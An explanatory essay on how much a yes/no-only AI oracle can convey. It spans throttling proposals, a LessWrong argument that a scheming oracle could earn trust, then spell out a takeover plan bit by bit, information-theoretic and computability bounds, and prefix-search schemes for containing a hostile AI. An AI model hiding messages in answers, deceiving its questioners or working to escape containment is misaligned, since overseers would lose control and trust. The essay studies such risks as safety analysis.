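# How Much an AI Oracle Can Convey, and Do, Through Yes/No Answers

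## The yes/no oracle and the argument over it

An AI oracle is an AI system that can affect the world only by answering people's questions. It has no robot arms, bank account or internet connection of its own. A person or group, the questioner, decides what to ask and what to do with the answers. The reference page *Oracle AI* on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and the risks of AI, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with first suggesting the name. Writers on the subject usually compare the oracle with two less restricted designs: the genie, which carries out its owner's wishes, and the sovereign, which acts on its own goals.

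If a machine much cleverer than people would be dangerous, an oracle is appealing because it might let people have the machine's knowledge without giving it any power to act. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, remarked in *Dreams of Friendliness* that "every now and then, someone proposes the Oracle AI strategy," and then argued against it.

Computability theory, the study of which problems a machine can solve at all, uses the word "oracle" differently. It means an imaginary black box that instantly gives the right answer to every question of one fixed kind, such as whether a given program will ever stop running. A reader of *Oracle*, a page on the LessWrong mirror site GreaterWrong, complained about the conflicting uses. The mathematical oracle has no aims and makes no mistakes, but an AI may not share either trait.

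The most restricted AI oracle answers only yes or no, perhaps with "undetermined" as a third option. A bit is the amount of information in one answer that is equally likely to be yes or no. An answer that the questioner could have guessed carries less than a bit, and entropy, the average information in an answer, measures how much less. Writing 1 for yes and 0 for no turns a series of answers into a binary string, a finite sequence of 0s and 1s. The transcript is the whole sequence of answers so far. (*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), a paper on the limits of safety checks for AI agents, uses the term in nearly the same way, for the finite record of a program's queries to a mathematical oracle and the replies.) There are 2^n possible transcripts of n answers, or 3^n if "undetermined" is allowed.

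Computers store text, pictures and software as binary strings, so a plan written in English is a string, and so is a program that would carry it out. In the common ASCII code, the letter A is 01000001. Someone can find out which letter an oracle has chosen by asking "Is the first bit 1?", "Is the second bit 1?" and so on. The eight replies no, yes, no, no, no, no, no, yes spell A. A page of 2,000 characters takes 16,000 questions in this code.

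### Throttling the answers

The case for limiting an oracle to yes/no answers starts from fear of a less restricted one. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, treats an oracle that can write free text as still dangerous because it can talk people into things. He calls this social engineering and thinks it is the oracle's quickest way to power. His evidence is informal games in which Yudkowsky played an AI locked in a box and other people played its gatekeepers, each with a $10 reward for keeping him in. Yudkowsky talked his way out in three of five games. Five games for small stakes are weak evidence about superintelligence, but they show that a determined human can sometimes persuade a gatekeeper with words alone.

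Armstrong still thinks the oracle is worth building, for reasons unrelated to how much information its answers can carry. A confined machine lacks the escape routes that a factory or a network connection would provide. People with opposed values could also agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately, whereas they would fight over the values of a machine that acts for itself. The builders can also add other controls besides the box.

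One of those controls is to limit the oracle's output. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), a peer-reviewed article in *Minds and Machines*, sets out the idea, and Armstrong restated it in the companion paper. An oracle that can reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" will need considerably longer to manipulate someone successfully, because it can't write sentences that flatter, threaten or promise. The questioner writes everything in the exchange except the one-word answer.

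Limiting the oracle to yes/no answers restricts the questioner less than it might seem, since complex questions break down into yes/no ones. To learn which of sixteen candidate drugs is the most promising, a laboratory can ask whether it is among the first eight, then halve the remaining group three more times. But that takes four answers instead of one, and each extra answer gives the oracle another chance to slip in a hidden message. An oracle that may give a probability to three significant figures has more room for a message in each reply, though Armstrong grants that needing fewer follow-up questions may make up for it. He doesn't quantify these effects. The claim is that throttling gains time, and how much depends on how many questions people end up asking.

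The passage also warns that an oracle can manipulate people through the content of its answers, by pushing human development in one direction rather than another. Even the strictest limit on how much it can say doesn't remove this risk. Suppose a laboratory asks whether a line of research will lead anywhere, and the oracle falsely answers "no" for reasons of its own. The laboratory drops the research because of that one word, even though the oracle has sent no secret code and made no speech.

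Restricting an oracle to yes/no answers does not limit what it can learn from its input. Armstrong rates restricting the input as one of the less useful measures, because a superintelligent system could deduce a great deal from any question and people could not tell how much they had revealed. A yes/no oracle may therefore have deduced a lot about its questioner by the hundredth question, even though it has given at most a hundred bits in return. He rates resetting the oracle after each run more highly, since this rules out some kinds of long-term plan. Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke later worked out a related design, the low-bandwidth oracle, which picks from a short fixed list of answers judged safe.

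The 2012 article reaches a guarded conclusion: an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI and remains potentially dangerous.

### A proof sketch against the yes/no oracle

Eight years later, the LessWrong user aiiixiii tried to show that even the narrowest oracle is a threat to humanity. The post, *A Proof Against Oracle AI*, is dated 6 March 2020 in the *Oracle AI* index on GreaterWrong, a LessWrong mirror. It assumes that an oracle able to say only yes or no is a superintelligent agent that wants to maximise some quantity. At some point, the oracle works out the best procedure for doing so. The rest of the argument needs four premises.

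- A plan is a finite string. The procedure is an algorithm, and anyone can write an algorithm down in 0s and 1s.
- Yes/no answers can spell any string, through questions like "is the first bit 1?"
- The oracle first earns trust. For a long stretch it answers every question correctly.
- People act on the result. They lack the oracle's overview, so they may set something dangerous going without noticing. If an attempt fails, the oracle can go back to behaving well and try again later.

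The first premise is sound because the text of a program is finite whether or not the program ever stops. This is a simpler reason than the author's, which is that the string is finite because the procedure eventually halts. The second premise is also sound, as the letter A shows, as long as somebody asks the questions.

There the sketch shifts between two scenarios. In the first, people ask for the plan bit by bit, write down the replies and run the result. In the second, they ask about whatever interests them, and the oracle arranges its answers so that the plan's string appears somewhere in the transcript. The second scenario gives the oracle very little influence. A truthful oracle can't arrange its answers, because the facts fix them, and a lying one only puts the string in a log that nobody is decoding. Finding a particular string in a long transcript also proves nothing, since a thousand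 coin flips will more likely than not contain the eight-bit pattern for the letter A. That leaves the scenario in which people ask for the plan.

One commenter asked why humans would ever ask whether the first bit is 1, and do so n times over. The commenter thought this unlikely and easy to prevent. Another reader, Spenser N, replied that a malicious user would do it. Such a user could tell the oracle that he wants a program to help him take over the world, ask whether the program's first bit is 1, and continue until he has the whole program. Spenser N admitted that the case is contrived, but still concluded that restricting the oracle to yes and no adds no real benefit to safety, and that everything depends on whether the system's aims are good.

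The reply does rescue the second premise, but it changes the scenario. In the original post the oracle has the sinister aim and dupes the humans, whereas in the reply a human has the aim and the oracle does what he asks. The reply's conclusion also goes further than its example supports. Having to ask sixteen thousand questions to get a single page of text is a real obstacle, and easy to notice if anybody is watching the log. Throttling was meant to cause this kind of delay.

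Many programs might help the bad actor take over the world, so "is the first bit 1?" has no true answer until one of them is picked. Unless he narrows his request to a single string, such as the shortest program that passes a certain test, the oracle picks the program, and therefore the plan.

In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) examined whether AI advice in general, including an oracle's answers, can help honest people and not dishonest ones. In their opening example, Claude Opus 5.5, a chatbot made by Anthropic, refused to help a user who wanted strategies for making a coworker unhappy, but supplied a list when the user claimed to be the intended victim and asked what to look out for.

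Their model has a defender and an attacker in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and an AI whose advice both can read. If the advice always lets the defender work out her best strategy, it also lets the attacker work out his, provided he can compute whatever she can and can solve the linear equations that lead from her strategy to his. A small example illustrates this. A treasure is hidden in one of two places, and each player picks one to search. A player who alone picks correctly gets 1, and otherwise each gets a half. If only the defender knows where the treasure is, she averages three quarters. If the AI tells both players, she averages a half, the same as if it had told neither.

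Mattsson and colleagues also found games in which giving out part of the information helps the defender without helping the attacker, while giving out all of it does not. So a short answer can sometimes be safer than a full one. This doesn't help much in Spenser N's case, because a user who collects every bit ends up with the full answer. The results hold for one-shot zero-sum games, and Mattsson and colleagues acknowledge that most dealings between people are not like that.

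Another commenter on the LessWrong post objected that the sketch shows such a takeover is technically possible but doesn't explain why the oracle would attempt it. One reply was that a system built to maximise its number of correct answers has reason to seek more computing power or easier questions. According to GreaterWrong's summary, Yudkowsky had made a similar argument in *Dreams of Friendliness*. He argued that finding the right belief among many wrong ones is itself a search with a goal, and that an oracle might conclude it could answer better if it turned all the matter outside its box into computers.

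People disagree about whether every oracle must be like this. According to LessWrong, Luke Muehlhauser, building on a draft by Daniel Dewey, distinguished oracles that have goals from mere question-answering systems that have none. A recent version of the goalless kind is the "Scientist AI" that Bengio, Richardson and colleagues describe in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). It takes a statement that is either true or false and returns the probability that it is true, or withholds the figure if releasing it looks too risky. The training never rewards a prediction for what happens after its release, so the predictor should have no stake in the outcome. They say earlier work on oracles dealt with how to contain a superintelligence once it existed, whereas they want to train one that is unlikely to develop preferences at all. Their safety argument depends on assumptions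 about the training, and they give only a list of requirements for one stage of it, the preparation of the data. If they succeed, they will have dealt with aiiixiii's scheming oracle but not with Spenser N's bad actor, because they leave deliberate misuse out of scope.

### Three separate questions

The people in this argument often talk past one another because they are answering different questions.

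What the answers can convey depends on the channel, not on the motives of whoever gives them. Eight yes/no answers can spell the letter A whether they come from a superintelligence, a clerk or a tossed coin. Mathematics can be used to determine how much information a transcript holds, how many questions a given plan takes and whether some plans are impossible.

How much an honest oracle can choose its answers depends on the question. If someone asks whether 91 is a prime number, arithmetic determines the answer. If someone asks for the bits of a program that would do a certain job, the questioner has chosen the job, but the oracle may choose the program. A dishonest oracle has a choice in both cases, and how it uses that choice depends on its aims and on the chance of getting caught.

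The number of bits an oracle conveys is a poor guide to what happens when people act on the answers. Sixteen thousand bits may spell out a plan that nobody carries out, while one "yes" when asked whether a reactor design is safe can get the reactor built.

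## Counting proofs: how much a series of yes/no answers can carry

Counting gives an upper limit on how much a transcript of yes/no answers can convey. Errors and lies can only lower the amount conveyed, so the simplest proofs assume that every answer is true.

### Drawing the questions as a tree

A questioner wants to know which of eight boxes holds a key, and the oracle knows. The questioner first asks, "Is it in one of boxes 1 to 4?" After a yes, the next question is "Is it in box 1 or 2?", and after a no it is "Is it in box 5 or 6?" A third question identifies which of the two remaining boxes holds the key. The possible answers form a tree with two branches after one answer, four after two and eight after three, and each of the eight ends corresponds to one box.

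Every way of asking yes/no questions makes a tree of this kind, because a strategy is a rule for what to ask after each run of answers. The number of ends can at most double with each question, so n questions give at most 2^n ends. The position of the key determines the answers, and therefore the end the questioner reaches. With nine boxes and three questions, there are at most eight ends, so at least two boxes lead to the same end. The questioner hears the same three answers whichever of the two holds the key, and so can't tell them apart. By the same argument, n yes/no answers can separate at most 2^n possibilities.

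The proof holds whatever the questions are about, so better questions can't beat the limit. It also implies that telling M possibilities apart with certainty takes log2 M questions, rounded up, where log2 M is the number of doublings needed to get from 1 to M. Twenty questions are enough for 1,048,576 possibilities, which is why people can win the game Twenty Questions.

In the example with the boxes, the second question depends on the first answer. The questioner could instead write down three questions in advance: is the key in boxes 1 to 4, is it in one of boxes 1, 2, 5 and 6, and is the box's number odd? These questions also form a tree with eight ends, with the same question at every fork on a level. So letting each question depend on earlier answers doesn't raise the limit. If all the possibilities are equally likely and the questioner may ask anything, it doesn't save any questions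 either.

Choosing each question after hearing the earlier answers does save questions when their form is limited. Suppose the questioner has to find a number between 1 and 1,000 and may only ask whether it is less than some chosen number. A questioner who can react to the answers needs ten questions, halving the range each time. If the questioner has to write the whole list beforehand, it needs 999 questions, one for each pair of neighbouring numbers. For example, only "Is it less than 401?" separates 400 from 401. Reacting to the answers also lets the questioner stop early when a likely guess turns out to be right.

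### Asking about likely things first

The 2^n limit treats every possibility alike, but a questioner usually has some idea which ones are likelier. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the paper that founded information theory, measured the uncertainty about an unknown X by its entropy:

H(X) = −Σ p log2 p

Here p is the probability of one possibility, and Σ means adding up over all of them. −log2 p is the number of times 1 must be halved to reach p. For a box with probability 1/8 it is 3, so eight such boxes give an entropy of 8 × 1/8 × 3 = 3 bits. If the questioner is already certain, the entropy is 0.

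Shannon gave the example of a source that produces the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Its entropy is 1.75 bits. A questioner who asks "Is it A?", then "Is it B?", then "Is it C?" needs one question half the time, two a quarter of the time and three otherwise. That averages exactly 1.75 questions, while halving the list of letters each time would always take two.

The match is exact only because each probability is a power of one half. Another of Shannon's sources gives A a probability of 0.4, C and D 0.2 each, and B and E 0.1 each, and its entropy is about 2.12 bits. A method devised by the engineer David Huffman finds the best questions by building the tree backwards from its ends. It joins the two least likely possibilities into one, adds their probabilities, and repeats until only one is left. B and E join first, with a combined probability of 0.2. C and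 D join next, making 0.4. The two pairs then join to make 0.6, and the last step joins them to A. Read from the top, the tree starts with "Is it A?" If the answer is no, the next question is "Is it C or D?", and a third decides within the pair. The questioner needs one question with probability 0.4 and three with probability 0.6, an average of 2.2.

No strategy can average less than the entropy. Suppose a tree puts possibility i at the end of a path of L_i answers, and imagine a fair coin choosing yes or no at each fork. The coin reaches that end with probability q_i = 2^(−L_i), and the q_i add up to at most 1 because the coin ends up in only one place. Since L_i = −log2 q_i, the entropy minus the average number of questions is

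Σ p_i log2(q_i / p_i).

For any positive number x, log2 x is at most (x − 1) / ln 2. If we replace x with q_i / p_i in each term, the sum is at most (Σ q_i − 1) / ln 2, which is zero or less. The average number of questions is therefore at least H(X).

The proof of the upper limit uses a cruder scheme than Huffman's. Shannon gave each possibility a path of log2(1/p) answers, rounded up to a whole number. The q_i then add up to at most 1, so all the paths fit in one tree if the shortest go in first. Rounding up adds less than one question to each path, so the average is less than H(X) + 1. In the five-letter example, this scheme takes 2.8 questions on average. Huffman's tree has the lowest possible average, so its average is also below H(X) + 1.

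Two later results bring the mathematics closer to how people ask questions. A real game of Twenty Questions ends when the questioner names the thing and hears "yes", whereas a Huffman tree can stop at a "no" that leaves only one candidate. *Twenty Questions Games Always End With Yes* (2010) proves that the average number of questions still lies between H(X) and H(X) + 1 if every game must end with a yes. Huffman's scheme can also require awkward questions, because it may ask about any of the 2^m groups that m candidates form. *Twenty (simple) questions* (2016) proves that if the candidates are numbered, "Is it less than c?" and "Is it equal to c?" are enough to keep the average to at most H(X) + 1.

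To match Huffman's average exactly for every set of probabilities, the questioner needs a larger set of allowed questions, though still far fewer than 2^m. *Twenty (simple) questions* gives a set of roughly 1.25^m questions and shows that for infinitely many values of m no much smaller set will do. Filmus and Mehalel (2021), in *Optimal sets of questions for Twenty Questions*, worked out the smallest size for every m, again up to a factor that grows more slowly than the size itself. If someone tries to make an oracle safer by vetting the form of the questions and permits only comparisons, the user needs at most about one extra question on average.

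### Answers the questioner could have guessed

Mutual information measures how much one answer tells the questioner. It is the entropy of X before the answer minus the average entropy that remains after it:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

If the laboratory thinks each of its sixteen candidate drugs is equally likely to be the most promising, its uncertainty is 4 bits. Asking "Is it among the first eight?" leaves 3 bits whatever the answer, so the answer carries one bit. Asking "Is it drug number 1?" yields less on average. A yes, which has one chance in sixteen, removes all 4 bits, but a no leaves fifteen drugs and 3.91 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 3.66 bits, so the answer carries only about a third of a bit on average. A single surprising answer can therefore carry more than one bit, but the average over both possible answers never exceeds one.

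If X determines the oracle's answer, the mutual information equals the entropy of the answer. It is one bit when yes and no are equally likely, 0.72 bits when the questioner expects a yes with probability 0.8, 0.08 bits when that probability is 0.99, and zero when the questioner is certain of a yes.

The probabilities describe what the questioner expects. A questioner who notices that 91 is 7 times 13 learns nothing from being told that it isn't prime. Shannon discussed a machine that computes the digits of π. Its output has zero entropy and needs no channel, since a second machine at the other end could compute the same digits. If building the second machine is impractical, he wrote, one can treat the digits as random. People who consult an oracle because they can't do the calculation themselves are in this position, so the answer gives them information even though it was already logically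 determined.

The information in a transcript is the sum of what each answer adds to the ones before it. Each answer adds at most one bit on average, so n answers give at most n bits. The wording of each question adds nothing, as long as the questioner chooses it using only what he already knew and the answers so far. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RE-SEARCH*, proved the limit in this form for a game between two language models. One model sees the research problem from a machine-learning paper and must work out the paper's main idea by asking up to 100 yes/no questions of a second model that has read the paper.

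A hundred bits could in principle tell 2^100 ideas apart, but the six models that played came nowhere near that. They played 200 papers, and a panel of judge models scored their guesses from 1 to 10. The first ten questions raised the models' scores by between 1.3 and 3.2 points and the next twenty by between 0.2 and 0.8. Three of the models gained almost nothing from the last seventy. One kept trying variants of a detail it had already confirmed, so it learned little from the answers. When the weaker models could choose from questions proposed by four models, they scored more than a point higher after thirty questions than they had alone. They often failed to think of good questions themselves, though they could recognise them.

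Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, tried something similar on mathematics, science and programming problems. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model made by Anthropic, wrote a solution, asked the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 ten yes/no questions about it, and revised the solution using the replies. Of the problems that Haiku had got wrong and Opus could solve, Haiku then solved 23% to 72% on the easier problem sets and 7% to 38% on the harder ones.

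Most of this improvement came from Haiku going over its work again, since the figures were 19% to 67% and 6.5% to 36% when it answered its own questions. Opus could also see the correct solution when it replied. In 31% of the problems that Haiku corrected, every reply was yes, which can't have told it much about where its mistake was. The experiment is still good evidence that a few bits help more when the receiver already has most of the answer.

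Seventeen yes/no questions are enough to give a small model the first five decimal places of the square root of 17, even if it can't calculate them. There are 100,000 possible strings of five digits, and 2^17 is 131,072, so the model can find the right string by asking questions of the form "Is the number the digits make less than c?" It doesn't need to know how to extract a root. It only needs a numbered list of possible answers, and each string of digits is already a number. Rinberg and colleagues also claim that some things lie beyond any series of yes/no questions, and they give these five digits as their example. Their claim holds for questions about the model's own working, but it is false in general.

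### The price of a 6,000-character plan

Spelling works the same way. A questioner who asks for a plan bit by bit needn't have thought of anything in it, but must ask about every bit of every character. A plan of 6,000 characters, or about a thousand words, takes 48,000 questions in the usual 8-bit code. At ten seconds a question, that is about 5.6 days without a break.

Many of those answers carry little or no information. Plain English characters in this code all begin with a 0, so the questioner can skip 6,000 of the questions. Other answers are easy to guess from the text so far. For example, after "the patien" the next letter is almost certainly a t.

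In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon estimated how many bits of information each character of English carries. He had a person guess a passage one character at a time, choosing among 26 letters and the space, and gave the right character after each mistake. In one passage of 129 characters, the person guessed 89 correctly. Shannon then had people keep guessing until they got each character, and counted the guesses. With a hundred characters of context, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100. From counts like these he calculated that each character carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits, or "something of the order of one bit per letter". The samples came from a single biography of Thomas Jefferson, and Shannon warned that there was considerable sampling error.

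Researchers have since repeated Shannon's guessing game with language models on far more text. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) used a model to predict 925 short stories from Reddit, and its figures work out at roughly 0.9 to 1.2 bits a character. Children's stories were lower and poetry was higher. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) found values within Shannon's limits at a hundred characters of context. As the context grew to about 10,000 characters, the figure for web pages kept falling slowly, while the figure for poems levelled off. If a plan is like ordinary web text, one bit a character is therefore probably too high for its later pages. A plan full of quantities and part numbers would be harder to guess than prose, and Shannon's alphabet had no digits.

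At one bit a character, the plan takes about 6,000 questions and 16.7 hours. Asking about one letter at a time would take more, because even an easily guessed letter needs at least one question and others need several. To get close to 6,000, the questioner has to treat long stretches of text as a single unknown. If he treats the whole plan as one, he needs on average less than one question more than the entropy of all 6,000 characters.

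Shannon imagined that the person guessing has an identical twin who always makes the same guesses. The twin could rebuild the passage from a list of the places where the guesses failed and the right letters for those places. Two copies of a language model can act as the twins. Arithmetic coding uses the model's predictions to compress a text into a short string of bits. The questioner asks whether each bit in turn is 1, then uses his own copy of the model to decode the string into the plan. Rinberg and colleagues note that the copies have to agree exactly, and that small numerical differences between computers can ruin the decoding.

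They report that gzip, a common file-compression program, shrinks most text to about a third of its size, and that language models shrink Wikipedia articles to about a tenth. The table converts these and the other estimates into numbers of yes/no questions, counting the original text as 8 bits per character.

| How the plan is coded | Bits per character | Questions | Time at ten seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
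| Standard 8-bit code | 8 | 48,000 | 5.6 days |
| gzip | about 2.6 | about 16,000 | about 1.8 days |
| Shannon's upper limit | 1.3 | 7,800 | 21.7 hours |
| Round figure for English | 1 | 6,000 | 16.7 hours |
| Language model, Wikipedia text | about 0.8 | about 4,800 | 13.3 hours |
| Shannon's lower limit | 0.6 | 3,600 | 10 hours |

These question counts are for one exact wording. A questioner who only wants the substance can ask for the plan in as few words as possible. When Rinberg and colleagues had Opus rewrite its solutions to mathematics and programming problems that way, the text became about four times shorter. The number of bits fell only by about half, because each character was harder to predict. A similar reduction would cut the plan from 6,000 questions to about 3,000.

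Armstrong's case for throttling rests on delay, which depends on how fast questions are asked as well as how many there are. Ten seconds per question is reasonable for a person typing, but a program that asked a thousand questions a second would have all 48,000 answers in 48 seconds, even without compression. So a yes/no rule slows things down only if someone also limits the rate of questions.

### A third answer

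If the oracle may also answer "undetermined", each reply carries up to log2 3 bits, or about 1.58. At that rate, conveying the 6,000-bit plan takes about 3,800 answers, or 10.5 hours at ten seconds each. In Gao and colleagues' game, the answering model could also reply "unknown", which raised the maximum for 100 questions from 100 bits to about 158.

An answer carries 1.58 bits only when the three replies are equally likely. The questioner therefore has to divide the possibilities into equally likely thirds and agree with the oracle which third "undetermined" stands for. If the word keeps its ordinary meaning and yes and no are equally likely, an answer carries about 1.37 bits when "undetermined" comes up one time in ten, and 1.07 bits when it comes up one time in a hundred. A refusal or a delay is also a symbol, like the timed spaces between letters and words in Shannon's account of the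 telegraph, so counting only the answers can understate what the channel carries.

### How big a message is and what it is worth

A limit on the number of bits is most useful for protecting something large. The weights of an AI model, the numbers it learned in training, can fill many gigabytes. Rinberg and colleagues discuss limiting how much data may leave the building where a company keeps them. If only 10 gigabytes can get out, no thief can take more than that, however he broke in. Rinberg and colleagues also suggest that the most capable models might act as yes/no oracles, sending only yes/no answers to a smaller model that would write the replies users read. At one answer every ten seconds, sending 10 gigabytes would take about 25,000 years.

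The counting proofs don't protect a short secret in this way, because they limit only how many different messages the oracle could have sent. Shannon left the meaning of a message out of his theory as "irrelevant to the engineering problem", since a telephone line has to work for whatever the callers say. If the questioner thinks yes and no are equally likely, the answer to "Is the patient allergic to penicillin?" carries one bit, the same as the answer to "Did the coin land heads?"

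The size of the reply also doesn't indicate how much the questioner ends up with. Suppose someone has two finished plans of 6,000 characters each and knows that exactly one would work. He asks the oracle whether it is the first. The answer carries at most one bit and takes ten seconds, and he then has a complete working plan that would have taken 16.7 hours to spell out.

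## Computability proofs: which plans can be spelled out by yes/no answers

A questioner who asks for one bit at a time can get any finite string out of a truthful oracle, including any plan that people could write down in full. A plan to keep a satellite flying forever would be an endless list of commands, but the questioner can instead ask for the program that produces the commands, which is finite, and run it. Similarly, a program that fits on a page can print as many digits of π as time allows.

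An infinite sequence is computable if some program, left running, would eventually print every term in order. Finitely many answers can convey computable sequences but no others. Suppose a questioner feeds a thousand answers into a mechanical procedure that then prints an infinite sequence. Writing those answers into the procedure itself would produce a program that prints the sequence without consulting the oracle, so the sequence is computable.

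Alan Turing found the best-known sequence that no program can print. It comes from a list of every program paired with every possible input. The nth digit is 1 if the nth run on the list eventually stops and 0 if it goes on forever. If a program H could print this sequence, it could tell whether any given run stops. Someone could then write a program D that reads a program's text, uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, D would stop exactly when it ran forever, which is impossible, so H can't exist.

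An oracle that knew Turing's sequence could supply its first thousand bits in a thousand yes/no answers, but it could never supply the whole sequence. This limit matters very little to a planner, because people can't write down or carry out an endless plan that follows no rule.

### The shortest program for a string

A million digits of π take far fewer answers to convey than the results of a million coin tosses, so the length of a string is a poor guide to the number of answers it needs. Kolmogorov complexity, or description length, is a better one. Fix a computer U that can run any program. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program p that makes U print x and stop:

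K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

A million zeros have a very small K, since the program only has to print 0 a million times. K depends on the programming language, but switching languages never changes it by more than the length of an interpreter, however long the string is, because a program in one language can be run in another by putting an interpreter in front of it. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, compares this to a self-extracting archive, a compressed file that comes with the program for unpacking it.

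Specifying x takes about K(x) yes/no answers. A questioner can ask for the shortest program for x bit by bit and run it, which takes K(x) answers and a few more to learn where the program ends. A mechanical procedure can need far fewer answers only if it already contains much of x. If a procedure v turns n answers into x, then v followed by those answers is itself a program for x, so K(x) is at most n plus the length of v.

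Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are 2^n strings of length n, but only 2^(n−c) − 1 possible programs shorter than n − c bits. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in 2^c can be compressed by more than c bits. *New Applications of the Incompressibility Method* shows that at least half of all strings can't be compressed by more than one bit, and at least three quarters can't by more than two. Fewer than one in a million can be compressed by more than twenty. English prose is one of the rare exceptions, so a 48,000-bit plan in English could shrink to about 6,000 bits.

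No program can compute K(x) for every x. If one could, a program a few thousand bits long could use it to search through all strings and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million. But no program under a million bits can print such a string. Shen describes an odd consequence that Gregory Chaitin drew from this argument. If someone tosses a coin a million times, the complexity of the resulting string almost certainly exceeds 100,000, but the usual axioms of mathematics can't prove it. (The 100,000 is a rough estimate.) A questioner can look for shorter programs for a plan by trying more candidates for longer, but generally can't be sure he has found the shortest.

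K is infinite for an infinite string that no program prints. *An All-Or-Nothing Flavor to the Church-Turing Hypothesis* (2017) measures such strings by the complexity of their first n bits. For a computable sequence, that complexity divided by n shrinks towards zero as n grows, because the same program works for every n and its only input is n, which takes about log2 n bits.

### Prefix search

The question "Is the first bit of the plan 1?" must refer to one fixed plan, as the case of Spenser N's bad actor showed. Asking instead whether any working plan has a 1 there doesn't solve the problem if the questioner asks about each bit separately.

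Suppose a manager has to staff a night shift from Ann, Ben, Cara and Dev, and writes each rota as four bits, with a 1 for each person who works. Ann or Ben must be there to unlock the building, and Cara or Dev must be there to run the machine. Ann and Cara refuse to work together, and Ben works only if Cara does, because she drives him. If the manager asks, for each person, whether some valid rota includes them, all four answers are yes. Combining those answers gives the rota 1111, which breaks the rule about Ann and Cara, because the four answers are true of different rotas.

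Prefix search avoids this by including the earlier answers in each new question. The questioner asks, "Is there a plan that begins with p and passes the test V?", where p is the string of bits found so far and V is the manager's four rules.

| Rota begins with | Meaning | Answer | Bits found |
|---|---|---|---|
| (anything) | any valid rota | yes | none |
| 0 | without Ann | yes | 0 |
| 00 | without Ann or Ben | no | 01 |
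| 010 | Ben, without Ann or Cara | no | 011 |
| 0110 | Ben and Cara only | yes | 0110 |

Three rotas obey the rules: 0110, 0111 and 1001. The search finds the first in numerical order. A truthful oracle cannot influence this choice, because the rules and the order of the questions settle every answer. If the manager had asked about 1 before 0 at each step, she would have chosen Ann and Dev.

The rota problem is a small case of satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Its formula is (A or B) and (not A or not C) and (not B or C) and (C or D). Satisfiability belongs to NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. *Average-Case Complexity* describes the general method as a binary search for the smallest solution, in which the questioner asks whether any solution comes at or before a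 given string.

Finding an m-bit plan by prefix search takes m questions, plus one to establish that a plan exists. The 48,000-bit plan would take 48,001 questions, only one more than spelling out a plan that someone has already picked. To spell out a fixed plan, the oracle only has to read it, but at the first step of a prefix search it has to determine whether any of 2^47,999 possible continuations passes the test.

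In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), Paul Christiano proposed prefix search as a way to get safe answers from a hostile superintelligence, which he pictured as a genie in a bottle. The genie gives a filter a proof of some theorem, and the filter tells people only whether the proof is valid and starts with the requested bits. The genie can't choose among the valid proofs, so it can't pick one that hides a harmful message. The filter reports after exactly ten minutes, so the genie can't signal through timing. Christiano later added that the scheme doesn't work because he could not show that the genies would cooperate, but this objection concerns their motives, not the search itself.

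Christiano counted two questions per bit, because he asked about 0 and then, after a no, about 1. He also mentioned a faster version that extracts a proof a trillion bits long with about 80 questions. When a commenter objected that so few answers couldn't identify a proof, Christiano explained that half of the questions find its length by binary search. The rest find how many random constraints to impose, such as "these particular bits add up to an even number". Each constraint rules out about half of the remaining proofs, so the right number leaves only one. The genie then has to send that proof in full, so its last message supplies the information that the 80 answers don't.

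### What the test leaves out

Prefix search finds a plan that passes V, but V may not test for everything the questioner cares about. Christiano raised the possibility that almost all cures for cancer also wipe out humanity. If so, a search for a cure would probably return a lethal one, even though the genie had no influence over the choice.

It also matters whether the questioner can run the test himself. A computer can check a proof quickly, so a wrong answer during the search will show up at the end. No program can check whether a plan to take over the world would succeed. If "succeed" had an exact meaning, a truthful oracle could still answer "Is there a plan beginning with p that would succeed?", but the questioner would have to trust the oracle that the finished plan would work.

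In his blog post *The NP genie*, Aaronson imagined an oracle whose answers never require trust, because it can reply only by pointing to evidence that would convince any competent person who looked at it, in at most 1,000 characters of plain English. One of his examples was the location of the wreck of Malaysia Airlines Flight 370. He noted that "hotter" and "colder" hints would be about as good, because the questioner could use them for a binary search. The Earth's surface is about 51 billion hectares, so 36 yes/no answers are enough to pick out a single hectare, which a ship can then search.

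The genie's silence is informative too. Ernest Davis, a commenter, suggested asking for the smallest counterexample to a famous conjecture. If the genie gave none, any counterexample would have to be too long to fit in 1,000 characters. Another commenter, Noah Stephens-Davidowitz, considered a request for a plan to solve climate change that humanity will expect to work. He doubted that people would judge such plans well, so the genie's plan would only have to sound good. He suggested then asking whether any argument would convince people that the plan was a bad idea, but still thought a hostile oracle far more likely to lead to dystopia than to utopia.

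### Why the form of the question matters

A login page is also a kind of yes/no oracle, but it answers only whether a guess matches the password exactly. A password of 12 random characters from a set of 64 has 72 bits, so guessing it takes about 2^71 attempts on average. An oracle that answered yes/no questions about the beginning of the password would reveal it in 72 questions. *Intrinsic Information Flow in Structureless NP Search* (2026) calculates that each right-or-wrong test of a hidden N-bit string conveys at most about N/2^N bits of information. This limit applies only when the questioner has no other access to the string, and it does not show that every problem in NP is hard to search.

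The questioner can turn a satisfiability question about a prefix into an ordinary satisfiability question by substituting the known values into the formula. Not every problem allows this. *Intrinsic Information Flow in Structureless NP Search* cites a result by Bellare and Goldwasser that, under certain assumptions about computational difficulty, some problems in NP have solutions that a questioner can't find efficiently by asking only whether solutions exist. The questioner might therefore be unable to get a plan from an oracle that accepts only one type of question, even if they could get it from a general oracle.

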